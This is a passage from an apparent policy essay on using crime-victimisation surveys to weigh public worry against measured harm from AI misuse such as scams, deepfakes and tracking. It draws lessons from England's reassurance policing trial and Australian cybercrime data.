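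Money sometimes prevents more harm when it is spent on a smaller problem. Suppose $10 million would prevent either 5% of the harm from scams or 30% of the harm from fake images. Spending it on scams would prevent 75 points of harm per 100,000 adults, and spending it on fake images would prevent 360. Estimating what a policy would prevent is usually harder than counting victims, so a government should try promising policies and measure the harm again.

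### Comparing worry with measured harm

A government that knows both how much harm people suffer and how much they worry about it can choose between four broad responses. The examples in this table are provisional, because nobody has yet measured all these harms with the same survey:

| | High worry | Low worry |
|---|---|---|
| **High harm** | Act: scams | Warn and protect: wrong answers from chatbots, if enough of them do serious damage |
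| **Low harm** | Inform, reassure or give people control: no clear case, though AI location tracking comes closest | Monitor: smart home devices used to terrorise someone |

Scams are the most secure choice of priority because they are both common and widely feared. Nobody knows what share of them involves AI, but some of the best responses don't depend on knowing. For example, a bank that delays a large payment to a new account protects the customer whether the scammer used a cloned voice or did the impression themselves.

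Wrong answers from AI are common but cause relatively little concern. They belong in the "high harm" row only if a survey finds enough people who lost money or became ill because of a wrong answer. If it does, warnings may not be enough, since people who aren't worried tend not to take precautions. Developers would have to build in protection, for example by making a chatbot tell users with chest pain to see a doctor.

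Location tracking, the AI misuse that Australians most expected, is harder to prioritise. "Tracking with AI" may be a small harm, but "tracking" as a whole is a serious one, because victims ranked online stalking as the worst cybercrime. The same evidence could therefore support reassurance or urgent action, depending on how a civil servant words the category. Giving people control over who can track them makes sense either way. Voce and colleagues recommend that apps have safeguards against tracking and tell their users about them. A phone could show its owner everyone who can see its location and let the owner remove them.

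Smart home devices came last among the misuses that Australians expected. But no survey has counted the victims, and an abusive partner who controls the lights and locks could do a lot of damage. Monitoring this harm would require asking about it in the next survey rather than assuming it is rare.

Sexual deepfakes could go in either of the "high harm" cells, because Australian adults ranked them low but many teenagers worried about fake images. A table based only on adults' answers would suggest warning the public about sexual deepfakes, even though many teenagers, the group most exposed to them, already worry about them.

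### Is reducing fear a proper aim?

Fear can lead people to give up useful technology even when the harm they fear never happens. Some people give up internet banking out of fear, and someone with hearing loss might refuse an AI captioning app because they worry that it will copy their voice. If the risk is tiny, correcting their view of it would help them.

American police treated fear of crime as a high priority in the early 1980s, then gave it less attention, according to the US Justice Department's COPS Office. Their interest revived when crime fell but fear did not. Some criminologists, in work summarised by the National Criminal Justice Reference Service, argue that the aim should be the right distribution of fear rather than as little as possible, with people worried enough to take sensible precautions but not so much that it causes public anxiety.

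*Burglars or Wardrobe Monsters* (Rogerson and Christmann) argues for putting less emphasis on fear reduction as a policy aim, for ethical and measurement reasons. It also finds that dropping the aim would make little difference to what community safety workers do. If the same is true of AI, a regulator could concentrate on preventing harm and lose very little.

### The English reassurance policing trial

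The National Reassurance Policing Programme tested whether police in England could close the gap between falling crime and the public's belief that it was rising. The £5 million programme drew on Martin Innes's idea of signal crimes and began in 16 neighbourhoods in October 2003. Residents could recognise the officers, who patrolled on foot, asked people which problems mattered most to them, and worked with other local services to fix those problems.

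*An evaluation of the impact of the National Reassurance Policing Programme* (Tuffin, Morris and Poole, 2006) compared six of the programme's neighbourhoods with six similar ones outside it. Interviewers phoned about 200 people in each area at the start and called the same people a year later.

| Measure | Trial areas | Comparison areas |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a listed crime or of public abuse in the past year | 42% to 32% | 38% to 32% |
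| Thought local crime had fallen | 12% to 27% | 11% to 15% |
| Felt safe walking alone after dark | 50% to 51% | 57% to 54% |

Confidence in the local police rose by 15 percentage points in the trial areas and by three in the others. Worry about crime fell in both groups, but only one of eight measures, worry about attack by strangers, fell significantly more in the trial areas. Without the comparison areas, the police could have taken credit for a fall in worry that was happening anyway. A government that ran a campaign about AI scams and then saw worry decline could easily make the same mistake.

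The fall in victimisation is encouraging but not conclusive. The trial areas started worse and finished level with the others, so some of their improvement may have been a return to normal after a bad year. When Tuffin and colleagues looked only at burglary, attempted burglary and property damage, they found no significant difference. Two of the six areas also did no better than their comparison areas on any of the main outcomes.

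People's sense of risk changed most for the problems the police had worked on. Compared with residents of other areas, those in the trial areas became less likely to expect graffiti or damage to their property. Their expectations of burglary and robbery, which were not the programme's main targets, changed no more than elsewhere. Tuffin and colleagues also concluded that visible, familiar officers alone could not change public perceptions. This suggests that an AI regulator would reassure people more by dealing with their complaints than by advertising its existence.

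Edge Hill University's *Reassurance Policing* recounts that critics called the approach "there, there policing". They worried that reassurance might replace protection. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Policing myths* points out that the original scheme was meant to reassure people, and that cutting crime became an aim only when the scheme went national. The Office of Justice Programs (2006) reports on ten more trial areas, which had no comparison areas. Public perceptions improved in all ten, but total recorded crime fell significantly in only one. These results fit the critics' fear, though a year is a short time to reduce crime.

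Governments can reduce fear of AI without reducing the harm it causes. Suppose a ministry introduces a "trusted AI" label for chatbots, and the share of people who worry about them falls from 50% to 40%, while the share harmed by them stays at 2%. The ministry could announce a success even though nobody was any safer, and some users might become careless. A survey that measures both worry and harm would show that only worry had fallen. Governments should therefore count a fall in fear as progress only if harm is also falling or was already low. They could also measure the damage caused by fear by asking how many people stopped using a helpful service because of it.

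### Objections to governing by survey

Surveys are better at detecting harms that people can name, so a government that relied on them alone would spend its money on scams and neglect unfair automated scoring. The best safeguard is to set aside money for audits before the survey results come in. The results should also list the harms that the survey can't measure, so that ministers don't assume those harms are absent.

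Surveys of past victims don't cover AI catastrophes, so governments should not use them to decide how much to spend on preventing one, just as fire services don't count kitchen fires to decide whether to prepare for an oil refinery explosion. Policymakers may still give more weight to precise figures on everyday harm than to vague ones on catastrophe. Keeping separate budgets for the two would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

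Officials could also use a low national average to dismiss a minority's concerns, as criminologists once did with fear in inner cities. This is easy to do when the sample includes few people from that minority. First Nations people were 4% of the 6,292 Australians who answered the AI questions, or about 250 people. If a harm affected 3% of them, the sample would contain only seven or eight First Nations victims. Interviewing extra people from such groups and publishing their results separately would address this. Weighting results by the severity of harm would also help. The Australian Institute of Criminology finds higher rates of cybercrime among First Nations people, people who aren't heterosexual, people who mainly speak a language other than English and people with a restrictive health condition. Voce and Morgan found that some of the overrepresented groups were even more overrepresented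 when they accounted for severity.

The delay in publishing survey results is the hardest problem to solve. The Australian results on AI crime came out about 18 months after the interviews, and even the main cybercrime survey for 2025 took almost a year to come out.

However, the harms change more slowly than the tools. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Australian computer users who suffered fraud or scams rose from 9.7% to 11.1%, while the share whose financial accounts were compromised fell from 17.7% to 15.8%. The Institute thinks tighter bank security may explain part of the fall. A government could reasonably have moved some effort from account security to scams based on those figures, even if they arrived a year late. For new threats, it would have to rely on incident databases and helpline calls, then use the survey to measure how widespread the threats had become.

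### Who could run it, and what it could change

A national statistics office would be the best choice to run the survey, since it can draw a random sample and has less reason than a regulator to want a particular answer. A regulator that ran its own survey would be tempted to find a lot of harm when asking for money and less when reporting on its work. For similar reasons, AI companies shouldn't run the survey, but a government could require them to say how many people use their products.

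The Australian Institute of Criminology already has much of what such a survey needs. It runs a yearly survey, has a harm index, and consults the police, the online safety regulator and the National Anti-Scam Centre about its questions. The survey's main weakness is that respondents come from online panels. The Australian Bureau of Statistics could provide a random sample and leave the questions to the Institute.

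Each year the survey team should publish:

- the share of people who suffered each harm, with a lower and an upper estimate of AI's involvement
- the same figures for groups at higher risk
- the severity weights, who chose them, and how the ranking changes under other reasonable weights
- answers to matching questions about worry
- the share of victims who reported the harm, and to whom

The questionnaire and anonymised answers should be public too, so that a company or campaign group that dislikes the ranking can check it. Headline figures could come out within three months and the detailed analysis later.

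The most obvious use of survey results is in setting enforcement budgets. Sherman and colleagues suggest dividing police funding by each area's weighted harm, averaged over five years so that a few serious crimes don't distort it. Five years is too long for AI, because an average for 2022 to 2026 would begin before ChatGPT came out. A consumer regulator could use two years instead, and move perhaps a tenth of its investigators at a time in case the estimate is wrong.

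The survey could also help set reporting thresholds. The American laws on frontier AI mostly cover single disasters. If an investment chatbot cost 1,000 users $500 each, no single case would look serious enough to report. A regulator could instead require a report once complaints about one product passed a certain number, and the survey would help it choose that number. About one in twelve of the Australian teenagers who suffered online sexual abuse appears to have told any authority. If victims of another harm reported it at the same rate, 100 complaints would mean about 1,200 victims.

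Victim support might change the most. In the Australian index, 10.9% of victims suffered 57.7% of the harm, and the Australian Institute of Criminology recommends giving priority to people who have suffered several kinds of cybercrime. Its *New research measures cybercrime-related harm* also proposes using the index to measure whether prevention works. Many victims need something other than a refund. A partner, former partner or relative was responsible for about a third of the online stalking and harassment incidents in the 2025 survey, so those victims may need a domestic violence service that can find spyware on a phone, and a fraud helpline focused on lost money would have little to offer them.
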